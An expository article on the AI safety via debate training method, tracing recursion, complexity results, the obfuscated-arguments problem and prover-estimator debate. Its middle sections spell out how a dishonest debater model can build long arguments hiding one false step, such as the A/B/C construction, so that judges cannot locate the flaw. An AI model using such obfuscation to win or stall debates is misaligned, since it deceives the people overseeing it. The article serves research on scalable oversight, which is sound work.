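# Obfuscated arguments in AI debate and the judging of long action sequences

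## How debate is meant to judge work too long to check

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on tasks whose results are too long or difficult for a person to check. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge weaker than either of them, and the judge's verdict determines each system's reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

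Debate is meant to address a problem with training AI systems on human ratings, which pushes them towards whatever people rate highly. This works well enough when a person can demonstrate the task, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper, or can at least recognise success, as when a simulated robot learns to do a backflip. It fails when a flaw is too subtle, or the work too long, for the person to see that anything is wrong, because ratings then reward whatever looks good. *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's debate research in 2019 by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compares this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which would encourage lazy and incorrect physics.

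### The training game

In the simplest version of debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge, who might be told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The system learns by self-play, debating copies of itself over many questions, and training strengthens whatever wins. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned Go this way. A novice cannot tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves is good, but if a second copy replies and the game runs to its end, the novice can count the score.

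The hope for debate rests on a hypothesis by Irving and colleagues that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a debater who lies will lose to a copy of itself that exposes the lie, and self-play should push both copies towards true answers. Nobody assigns either debater to the false side, and the two may give the same answer. They must still compete, because if both were rewarded for seeming honest, they could settle on the same consistent falsehood and neither would have a reason to expose it.

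Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a training method. The debaters' statements and the judge's verdicts shape which answers the system learns to give, and after training it can answer without a debate. In a later variant, described in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the debate continues during use. A second model looks for flaws in the first model's output, which is trusted unless the second model objects. Human judges still take part only in training. Because their time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 training another model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it decide most debates. That model can be weaker than the debaters, provided that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

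### From a large code change to one fact

Suppose an AI system has changed many files in a large program, and a human expert would need days to review the change properly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use a case like this to show how a debate narrows. One debater, the proposer, wrote the change and defends it, while the other, the critic, looks for faults.

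The critic says that one function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The proposer traces the function line by line on that input and maintains that the value is right. The critic then picks out one line, which calls a function from a library (code that other people wrote and the program uses), and says that the library function does not do what the proposer thinks. The proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the documentation describes one version of the library and the production servers run another. The judge can now settle the debate by looking up the version number, without having to understand the change or even the function.

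At each turn the debaters broke a claim into smaller ones, called *subclaims*, and continued with just one of them. The claim that the change is correct rests on claims about what each function does, which rest on claims about the function's lines, and so on. Written out in full, these claims would form an *argument tree*, with the main claim at the top, layers of subclaims beneath it, and at the bottom the leaves, which are claims the judge can check directly. *Recursion* is the procedure of choosing one subclaim, debating only that, then choosing one of its subclaims in turn.

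Recursion needs a rule that refuting one point is enough to defeat the opponent's whole argument. In the code example, a single broken function makes the whole change faulty, so the critic can ignore the other functions, and the judge takes the undisputed subclaims as agreed. Human competitive debaters, by contrast, lose credit if they leave some of their opponents' points unanswered. Arguments that pool many weak pieces of evidence fit the recursive rule less well, since refuting one piece may settle very little. For those, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a critic can attack a weak point only if the opponent has overstated it.

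The critic also has to commit to the error it names. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied, where the critic names Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 as the first mistake. If the lemma is correct, the critic cannot move on to another one, because it claimed that this was the *first* mistake. The judge then has to check only a single inference, and may be able to do so by its form without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves an uneasy feeling. The theory assumes that people can reliably check inferences about things they do not understand, which is an empirical question.

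Early trials with human debaters gave some reason for this concern. Barnes and colleagues found that in free-form debates a dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or steer the conversation back to the strongest part of their case. Capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate still did not reliably reach the right answer. The team therefore wrote recursion into the rules. The debaters settle on one claim, the next round covers only that claim, and the judge decides the whole debate based on the last, narrow round.

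Two properties determine whether a game like this gives the right rewards. *Completeness* means that an honest debater can win with a true answer. If the code change is correct, the proposer has a good reply whichever function or line the critic attacks, and the fact the judge finally looks up supports the proposer. *Soundness* means that a dishonest debater gains nothing by defending a false answer. If the change contains a bug, the critic can lead the debate to it and the proposer loses. Each property is easy to get without the other. For example, a judge who rejected every change would make the game sound but not complete, because the proposer would lose even when the code was correct.

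The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues defines completeness and soundness in terms of probabilities. A protocol has completeness c if the honest side can get a true claim accepted with probability at least c against any opponent. It has soundness s if no opponent can get a false claim accepted with probability above s when the honest side follows the protocol. The definition requires c to be above one half and s to be below it, so repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s.

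### One path through the tree

Suppose each claim splits into 4 subclaims, over 6 levels. The resulting tree has 4^6 = 4,096 leaves at the bottom, and a judge who spent five minutes checking each one would need about 341 hours. A debate follows a single path down to one leaf. At each level the proposer states 4 subclaims and the critic picks one, so the proposer states 24 in all. A seventh level would quadruple the number of leaves to 16,384 but add only 4 subclaims to the debate. In general, with q subclaims per claim and d levels, the tree has q^d leaves, but the proposer states only q × d subclaims in a debate.

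If one leaf out of 4,096 is false, a judge who checks a random leaf without any debate will miss it 4,095 times in 4,096. A leaf reached through debate is stronger evidence because the critic wins by reaching a false one. If a strong critic does its best and still ends on a true leaf, there was probably no false leaf to reach. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, but one game between strong players is evidence about which opening was better.

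Some arguments look more like a chain than a tree, with every step depending on the one before. The 2018 paper proposes cutting the chain in half. The proposer states what holds at the midpoint, the critic says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on the half in dispute. About 20 cuts reduce a chain of a million steps to a single step.

In the proposal's one small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from 6 pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Irving and colleagues then had two programs take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images when the other had to name its false digit in advance, but on only 74.4% when the other could switch digits during play, so committing to a claim mattered a good deal.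 The experiment is weak evidence about long arguments, because the game lasted only six moves and the programs ran 10,000 simulated continuations before each one, which brought them fairly close to perfect play.

### What a judge with little time can decide

Irving and colleagues also asked which problems debate could solve in principle, using computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. Theorists use this as a rough standard for what is feasible to compute. Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm that makes no mistakes.

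Working alone, such a judge can answer the problems in the class P. If one AI system may offer a solution for the judge to check, the judge can also answer those in NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a much faster way to search than trying every group, but checking a proposed group is easy. Adding a critic lets the judge also answer whether the proposer has a statement that stands up to every reply the critic could make. Each further round adds another layer of "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move", and if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can answer the problems in PSPACE.

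PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of *memory*, however long it takes. These computations can be very long, because a computer can reuse memory but not time. For example, a counter with 100 binary digits fits on one line of paper but can run through 2^100 values, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves is in PSPACE, and so is running a deterministic simulation for an exponential number of steps, provided that its state stays small. The 2018 paper proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as a series of alternating moves and replies, which is the form a debate takes. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than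 NP, though nobody has proved it.

Counting primes illustrates the theorem. The proposer states the number of primes below 2^100 and the number in each half of that range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the critic says which. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. After 100 rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does only some addition and one primality test, even though the original range contains more numbers than any computer could list.

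A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), analyses how much of a debate the judge has to read. In the method it analyses, the proposer writes out an entire computation and the critic points to one step that does not follow. The judge reads the critic's pointer and then the values at that step. For a computation of s elementary logic operations, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations. The paper also proves that, for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

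### Debaters who can compute anything

These savings apply only to the judge. The 2018 theorem puts no limit on how much the debaters compute. Irving and colleagues list this, along with the assumption that the judge never errs, among the simplifications that richer theory should remove.

In the prime-counting debate, the critic generally has to know the true count to say which half has the false one. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes on the order of 2^(n/2) steps to count the primes below 2^n. For 2^100 that is about 10^15 steps, which is large but not unreasonable. For 2^400 it is about 10^60, far beyond any machine, although the judge's part of the debate grows only from 100 rounds to 400. The theorem does not distinguish between the two cases because it assumes the critic can compute anything.

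In the code review, the same assumption means that the critic always knows where to look. It knows which function contains the bug, then which line, then which library version is to blame, so at every level of the tree it takes the branch that leads to the flaw. The argument for soundness depends on this knowledge and fails when a debater can tell that an argument is wrong but not where the error is.

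## The flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano had fixed most other problems in their trials with human debaters by changing the rules, but they found no fix for this one.

An *obfuscated argument* defends a conclusion that both debaters know is false. A few wrong steps make the argument invalid, but it has so many steps that nobody is likely to find a wrong one by looking through it. Neither debater knows where the wrong steps are. The honest debater may have an excellent argument for the true answer, and can infer that the other argument fails somewhere. But about any particular step, it can truthfully say only that the step is probably correct.

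### An honest argument that looks the same

The judge cannot reject all such arguments, because some honest ones look just like them. Suppose the conclusion is true and the argument for it is long and *conjunctive*, meaning that it fails if any one of its steps is false. The dishonest debater replies that one of the steps is wrong but that it cannot say which. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it, and another who says the chance is too high. Checking a few steps hardly helps, because all the steps in the honest argument are right and so are almost all the steps in the obfuscated one.

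If the honest debater could convince the judge that any flaw in its argument would have been easy to find, the opponent's failure to find one would count as evidence that the argument is sound. Barnes and Christiano point out that a flaw may not be easy to find, or that the honest debater may not know whether it would be. Even if the debater does know, its knowledge may come from long experience with similar problems, which it cannot convey to the judge in a debate.

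### Flaws that one debater hides

An ordinary dishonest argument contains a flaw that its author knows about and hopes to hide. The rules developed in the experiments handle this case fairly well. When each debater accuses the other of a mistake, the judge doesn't know which accusation to pursue, but the debaters do. Barnes described the team's solution in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP. Whoever chooses where the debate goes next loses a small part of their score. An honest debater who knows of a real mistake can accept this loss several times, because it regains the points when the debate reaches the mistake. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find.

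Ambiguous wording can also hide a flaw. Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, in which the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air in one claim and the ice alone in another. Their remedy, *cross-examination*, is to question a copy of the debater saved just after it made the claim, before it knew which part of its argument the opponent would attack. Whichever meaning the copy gives, one of the two claims is false.

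Both rules work by getting the debaters to reveal something they know and the judge does not. They fail against an obfuscated argument because neither debater knows where the flaw is, including the one who built the argument.

### Building a tree with one false leaf

A debater can build an obfuscated argument without deciding where to put the error. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues that it is true and that it implies their answer, then defends each of those two claims in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or can assume so many false claims from earlier rounds that almost anything is easy to defend.

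They also work through a version in formal logic, which shows exactly where the error goes. Let F be the false claim. The debater picks a proposition A that is 50% likely to be true and makes two subclaims:

- (1) A
- (2) A implies F

Together these imply F. In logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. Since F is false, subclaim 2 is false if A is true, and subclaim 1 is false if A is false. Exactly one of them is wrong, and a debater has to know whether A is true to tell which.

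To defend subclaim 1, the debater picks another proposition, B, that is also 50% likely, and makes two more:

- (1.1) B implies A
- (1.2) (B implies A) implies A

If A is true, both of these are true, because anything implies a true statement. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, which is 1.1 if B is true and 1.2 if B is false. The debater defends subclaim 2 in the same way, with a new proposition C in place of B and "A implies F" in place of A. A true claim therefore splits into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false. The tree starts from a single false claim, F, so it has exactly one false leaf at every depth.

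The roundabout form of 1.1 and 1.2 matters because if the debater had supported A with just "B" and "B implies A", a true A might have rested on a false B, giving the honest debater extra false leaves to find.

After 10 splits the tree has 1,024 leaves, one of them false. The dishonest debater has had to state only 20 subclaims, two at each level of the path the debate took. The honest debater has to choose a branch at each level without knowing which one contains the false leaf. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says the honest debater can "do no better than random guessing", so the debate ends on the false leaf about once in 1,024 tries. A judge who checked 100 leaves at random would find the false one about 10% of the time. With 20 splits there are more than a million leaves, and the same 100 checks would find it about once in 10,000 attempts.

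*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves that choosing the leaves more cleverly would not solve the judge's problem. Take a tree with d levels of two-way splits, in which every claim needs both of its subclaims. For any method of making m checks, there is a flawed argument whose acceptance rate differs from the sound argument's by at most m/2^d. For 100 checks and 10 levels, that is again about 10%. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole tree, picks each check based on the results of earlier ones and has an honest critic to help. It assumes that the checker can learn how a human would judge a leaf only by asking, and that every leaf is a different question. An argument could be easier to check if its subject matter hints at where the mistake is.

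### A number that is hard to factor

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, which nobody could find when they wrote. The debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, a fast procedure that can show a number is not prime without revealing its factors, and proves that the test is correct. The dishonest debater claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it, choosing X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are equally likely to be wrong.

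If the honest debater always knew which half to attack, it could find a factor in about a thousand rounds by repeatedly halving the range. It doesn't know, so it can say only that at least one of the two claims is false. But the dishonest debater can also say that at least one claim in the proof of the primality test is false.

Barnes and Christiano do not think that this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring the number. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that there is none, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would mean very little. Judges could also learn to distrust all arguments of this type. Arguments that look more like honest ones are harder to deal with, and Barnes and Christiano note that people have believed incorrect proofs for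 years.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by the researchers behind doubly-efficient debate, considers a way to expose the dishonest debater here. The critic multiplies two primes it has chosen and gives the result to a fresh copy of its opponent. If the copy says this number has no factors either, the critic can produce them. If the copy says it does not know, that answer undercuts the opponent's confident claims about RSA-2048. For this to work in general, the critic must be able to make up problems it already has the solution to, and the opponent must be unable to tell them from the real one. The post gives a counterexample based on a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure that is very hard to run backwards, where making up a solved problem is itself intractable. In the discussion below the post, the researchers say they do not know how to make this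 protocol work.

### What the physics debates showed

The experiments behind the 2020 report used questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The debaters knew a good deal of physics. The judges were online workers. Some early judging was careless, so the team began accepting only workers who answered five out of five critical reasoning questions correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, to ensure that the debate questions would be hard for them. In the earlier stage of the work, Barnes and colleagues had aimed for judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time within 10 minutes.

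Barnes and Christiano write that, as far as they can tell, a debater can build an indistinguishable obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. They show three such arguments as trees, for problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each dishonest answer in a tree rests on dishonest answers to smaller questions. At the early branch points it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without going through every node.

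For comparison, Barnes and Christiano drew parts of the honest trees. Two had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree filled in. The debaters barely disagreed at the leaves. In the widest gap, one gave a claim a probability of nearly 100% and the other gave it 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. They also judged that the honest debater would probably lose at one node, as written, in a tree about three icebergs. It would have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

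The report contains these worked trees and some example debates, but no success rate. In her interview with Filan, Barnes said that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had come up with several of these arguments, "eyeballed" them, and concluded that a debater could become good at making them with practice. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues go further and suggest that training is likely to drift towards obfuscation in some settings. The trees make that plausible, since people produced them for everyday physics without any cryptographic trick, but the 2020 work trained no AI debaters.

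### Debating whether the argument is suspicious

A reader of the 2020 report suggested that the honest debater should switch to debating whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but they worried that an expert's reasons for suspicion are often hard to defend in a debate. A physicist who has solved many problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might notice that an argument looked odd because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. The judge has the same difficulty with most of the questions debate is meant for.

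The argument's general features also do not settle whether it is honest or obfuscated. An obfuscated argument does not reflect how anyone reached its conclusion, but an honest one may not either, because an expert who relied on intuition has to spell out steps for the judge that they never went through.

Another option is to let the judge decline to decide. In the version of debate in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a debate can end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. This keeps an obfuscated argument from winning, but a debate with an honest argument that looks the same will also end undecided. The update acknowledges that, under its less structured form of debate, some questions would take an extremely large amount of resources to resolve and others may be impossible. Barnes, discussing a different rule with Filan, said that she was as worried about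 dishonest debaters forcing a draw as about them winning, since a method that keeps producing draws is unusable.

### Writing the whole argument out

The 2018 result covered PSPACE, and the team's cross-examination rule had extended it to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in *MA*, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin, who is powerful but untrustworthy, writes a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random choices and accepting a small chance of error. MA is therefore close to NP, and in practice covers roughly what a debater can write out in full and someone can then check.

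That excludes much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can, in a reasonable time, write an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step. Experts' concepts keep their reasoning short, and they often trust those concepts because of experience. An AI system that has learned useful rules of thumb from its training data would have the same trouble. Its own argument might be brief, while a version that a human could follow would be enormous.

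Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, works for arguments short enough to write out in full. The proposer must write every step in a form that a human could judge, so the critic only has to name a wrong one. If writing and checking the argument takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. Obfuscation no longer works, because a critic who has time to read all 1,024 leaves will find the false one.

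However, the proposer then has to write out the whole tree instead of one path through it, so the debate loses the efficiency that recursion was supposed to bring. For a large code change, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why those savings are hard to recover. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to explain to a human. The full argument has a million steps. A debate with one level of recursion would need only about 2,000, because the proposer lists its own 1,000 steps and then explains the one the critic picks. But if one of the 1,000 is false and neither debater can tell which, the critic has to have all of them explained, and the debate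 takes about a million steps. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats this as the main way a debate could reach a different verdict from a human who checked everything.

Barnes and Christiano allow for one kind of argument that is too large to check in full. Such an argument is robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong. If an argument fails only when at least a tenth of its leaves are false, then 44 random checks will find a false leaf in a failed argument about 99% of the time, whether the tree has a thousand leaves or a billion. Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, is designed for arguments that are robust in this way.

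## Prover-estimator debate and what it proves

In prover-estimator debate, nobody has to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. One debater, the *prover* (Alice), answers the question, splits claims into subclaims and chooses which subclaim to pursue. The other, the *estimator* (Bob), only states how probable the subclaims are. In earlier recursive debates the critic made that choice, so a critic who could not locate the flaw had to guess. If Bob suspects a flaw but cannot locate it, he can instead lower all his probabilities a little, and Alice then has to show that a particular one is wrong.

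*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol together with a preprint whose main theorem turned out to be wrong. The mistake was in the definition of *stability*, which limits how fast errors grow from subclaims to the claim above them. The preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and repaired the theorem by using marginal probabilities instead. They co-authored the July 2026 revision with Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

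### One round

In the corrected protocol, Alice first gives a yes-or-no answer to the question, and Bob states how probable he thinks "yes" is. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims that together settle whether it is true.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, and these imply a new probability for the claim itself.
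4. Alice gains the gap between Bob's old and new figures if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

Suppose Bob gave a 40% probability to the claim that a code change is correct. Alice says this is too low and splits the claim into three, one for each function in the change. If Bob's probabilities for the functions imply 70% for the whole change, Alice gains 0.3. If she had said "too high", she would have lost 0.3. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the verdict, counted as 1 or 0, replaces Bob's new figure.

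The protocol gives later rounds more weight. With k rounds remaining, it multiplies the gap by (1/ρ)^k, where ρ is the stability bound, so each round counts ρ times as much as the one before.

### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer with 10 subclaims that must all be true. One is false, but nobody knows which. In the older protocol, a critic would have to pick it out and would fail nine times in ten. Bob instead gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice pursues is probably true, so his estimate is off by 0.1, which is about the most she can gain. If she splits this subclaim into ten more in the same way, Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false (a tenth of 10%), and she can gain about 0.01.

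Alice does not gain even that on average over many debates. If the judge ruled on the first subclaim she picked, and she had said Bob's 90% was too low, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, for an average gain of zero.

Bob also has to say how the subclaims depend on one another. If he treated the ten as independent, 90% for each would imply a 35% chance that all of them are true. That would contradict his view that Alice's answer is wrong, and Alice could gain from the difference. Under the protocol, he therefore has to give a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, of which there are 2^10 = 1,024. He puts 10% on each of the ten combinations with exactly one false subclaim. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the main claim has a 0% chance, and Alice gains nothing.

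### What stability requires

A dishonest Bob can do the same thing to an honest argument. Suppose Alice's answer and all ten subclaims are true. Bob says the answer is wrong and again puts 10% doubt on each subclaim. His estimates are consistent with one another, so Alice gains nothing in that round, and his estimate for the subclaim she pursues is off by only 0.1. His error can shrink to 0.01 at the next level and 0.001 at the one after. Bob was completely wrong about the answer, but hardly any error is left to punish by the time the judge rules.

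Stability limits how quickly Bob can shrink his error. An argument is ρ-stable if, at every split, errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the parent claim by at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds of them do. If there are 12 studies, 8 are favourable, and overturning 2 of those would remove the majority. The least conspicuous way for Bob to make the main claim come out false is to doubt 2 of the 8, chosen at random. This makes each of the 8 wrong with probability 1/4 and the main claim wrong with certainty, so ρ = 4.

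If only 7 of the 12 studies were favourable, overturning one would be enough, and ρ would be 7. A conjunctive argument with 10 steps has ρ = 10, the maximum for 10 subclaims.

The probabilities in this definition are *marginal*, meaning that each is the chance that a single subclaim is true, considered by itself. A *conditional* probability is the chance that a subclaim is true given how other subclaims turned out. When Bob spreads his doubt over ten true subclaims, each marginal probability is off by only 10%. But he also says that if the first nine are true, the tenth is certainly false, so that conditional probability is as wrong as it can be. A definition that considers only small conditional errors would exclude this pattern, even though Bob can use it.

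The preprint also proved that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. The revision omits this result and leaves open which kinds of problems have stable arguments.

### The two halves of the theorem

The completeness half requires that Alice can answer every subclaim that comes up and that her argument is ρ-stable. Then, in a debate with d levels, she can secure an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power Bob has. If each requirement fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee holds on all but a fraction 2γ of them.

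This score comes from a small bonus that Alice receives at the start, proportional to the probability Bob gave her answer. Bob can deny her the bonus by lying about the main claim, but he must then remove his error before the judge rules. If he removes it suddenly, Alice gains the gap between his old and new figures. If he removes it gradually, stability lets the error shrink by at most a factor of ρ per level, while each gap becomes worth ρ times as much. The proof shows that Bob loses at least ρ times what he gained by lying.

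The requirement that Alice can answer every subclaim rules out a useless kind of stability. In the discussion under the 2025 post, Irving explained that one can rewrite a problem algebraically so that it always has plenty of independent evidence. This doesn't help if Alice cannot answer the resulting questions.

Soundness needs neither condition. For any strategy Alice adopts, however obscure her subclaims, some Bob of limited size keeps her average score to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as far as desired as Bob is made larger. Instability therefore makes an argument for a true answer lose, but it does not let a false answer win.

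The proof works because Bob can give probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth. Similarly, a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain does not know whether it will rain, but people with the same information may be unable to profit by betting against the forecast. The proof starts by having Bob assign equal probabilities to every combination of answers. If a test that uses Alice's abilities can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them in the direction the test indicates and repeats the process. A standard result limits how many adjustments are possible. When no such test remains, Alice has no reliable way to say which of Bob's probabilities is wrong, or in which direction.

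This shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it does not give a way to find him. Every adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the procedure cannot be run. Training would have to find such a Bob another way. The theorem also assumes that the judge's verdicts at the leaves are correct. When a reader asked about judges with a consistent bias, Irving replied that such a bias can spoil the result even if people evaluate the whole tree.

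Together the two halves imply that if training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε is a small error allowance. This is a *Stackelberg* equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The result is an average over questions, so the judge can still reward the wrong side in an individual debate.

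### How large Bob has to be

The theorem bounds Bob's size by a constant times q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims per split and n is the length of the question. Size counts steps, each of which may consult Alice. The factor 2^(3q) arises because Bob must track all 2^q combinations of answers. The factor is 512 for 3 subclaims, about a billion for 10, and about 69 billion for the 12 drug studies. The paper therefore treats q as a small constant.

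The margin η also requires a lot of computation. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed 1/256, or about 0.0039. An Alice who is right on 90% of questions can get up to 0.0035 plus η. Separating the two requires η below 0.0004, which makes 1/η² more than six million. The abstract describes Bob's computational needs as "comparable" to Alice's, which is fair in complexity theory because they grow polynomially when q is fixed. These are upper limits from a proof, and a trained network might need far less computation, but they give little reason to expect that Bob will need only a small amount.

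In return, training needs fewer debates. In the older protocol, Bob would need about q^d debates to catch a single flaw if he picked branches at random. Prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after about ρ^d debates. For the drug example over three levels, that is 64 debates instead of 1,728.

A later protocol by Li and colleagues covers the same class of stable problems and gives stronger guarantees. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim at random, using weights calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says that 8 of 12 studies favour the drug, when no majority does. At least 2 of those 8 must be unfavourable, so Bob exposes her at least a quarter of the time by picking one of the 8 at random. Over three levels, he catches a false answer with probability at least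 1/64. Honesty is then the best strategy for both debaters on every question, not just on average, whatever the other does.

The limit that Li and colleagues proved for conjunctive trees is a special case of a more general result. Any protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts needs a number of verdicts proportional to ρ^d. In a conjunctive argument ρ equals q, so ρ^d is the number of leaves in the tree.

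### Whether this answers the 2020 problem

Barnes, who co-wrote the 2020 report, commented on the result under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work, but did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it, but the July 2026 revision has the same title.

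Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the 2025 safety case sketch, asked Barnes for her reasons and suggested two possibilities. She might already have thought that obfuscation threatened only completeness, in which case he thought the result should still be news to most people who knew of the problem. Or she might have thought that the Bob in the proof was too inefficient to matter in practice. Barnes replied that she had always regarded obfuscation as a completeness problem, because you can get soundness simply by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Her main objection was that the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 report.

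In 2020 Barnes and Christiano were looking for a way to tell long, conjunctive honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and had already made an exception for robust arguments. Barnes understood the preprint's definition of stability to exclude any argument in which errors accumulate. The corrected definition allows conjunctive arguments, but with ρ = q, so the protocol is no more efficient than searching the whole tree. The lower bound from Li and colleagues suggests that better rules would not help unless they used something besides the judge's verdicts.

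For stable arguments, the protocol lets a debate follow one path through the tree without giving a dishonest Alice an advantage, whereas doubly-efficient debate required Alice to write out the whole argument. It also gives Alice a reason to look for a stable argument, since she needs only one. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she thought it was easy to find things a system could know without a compact, stable argument for them, and cited Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without supervision.

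Irving agreed with her overall assessment and emphasized experiments. He thought that most studies of debate since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation. Pfau suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible to them but not to the judge. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue from a sense of what makes a proof natural. Pfau did not know what independent evidence would look like in that test.

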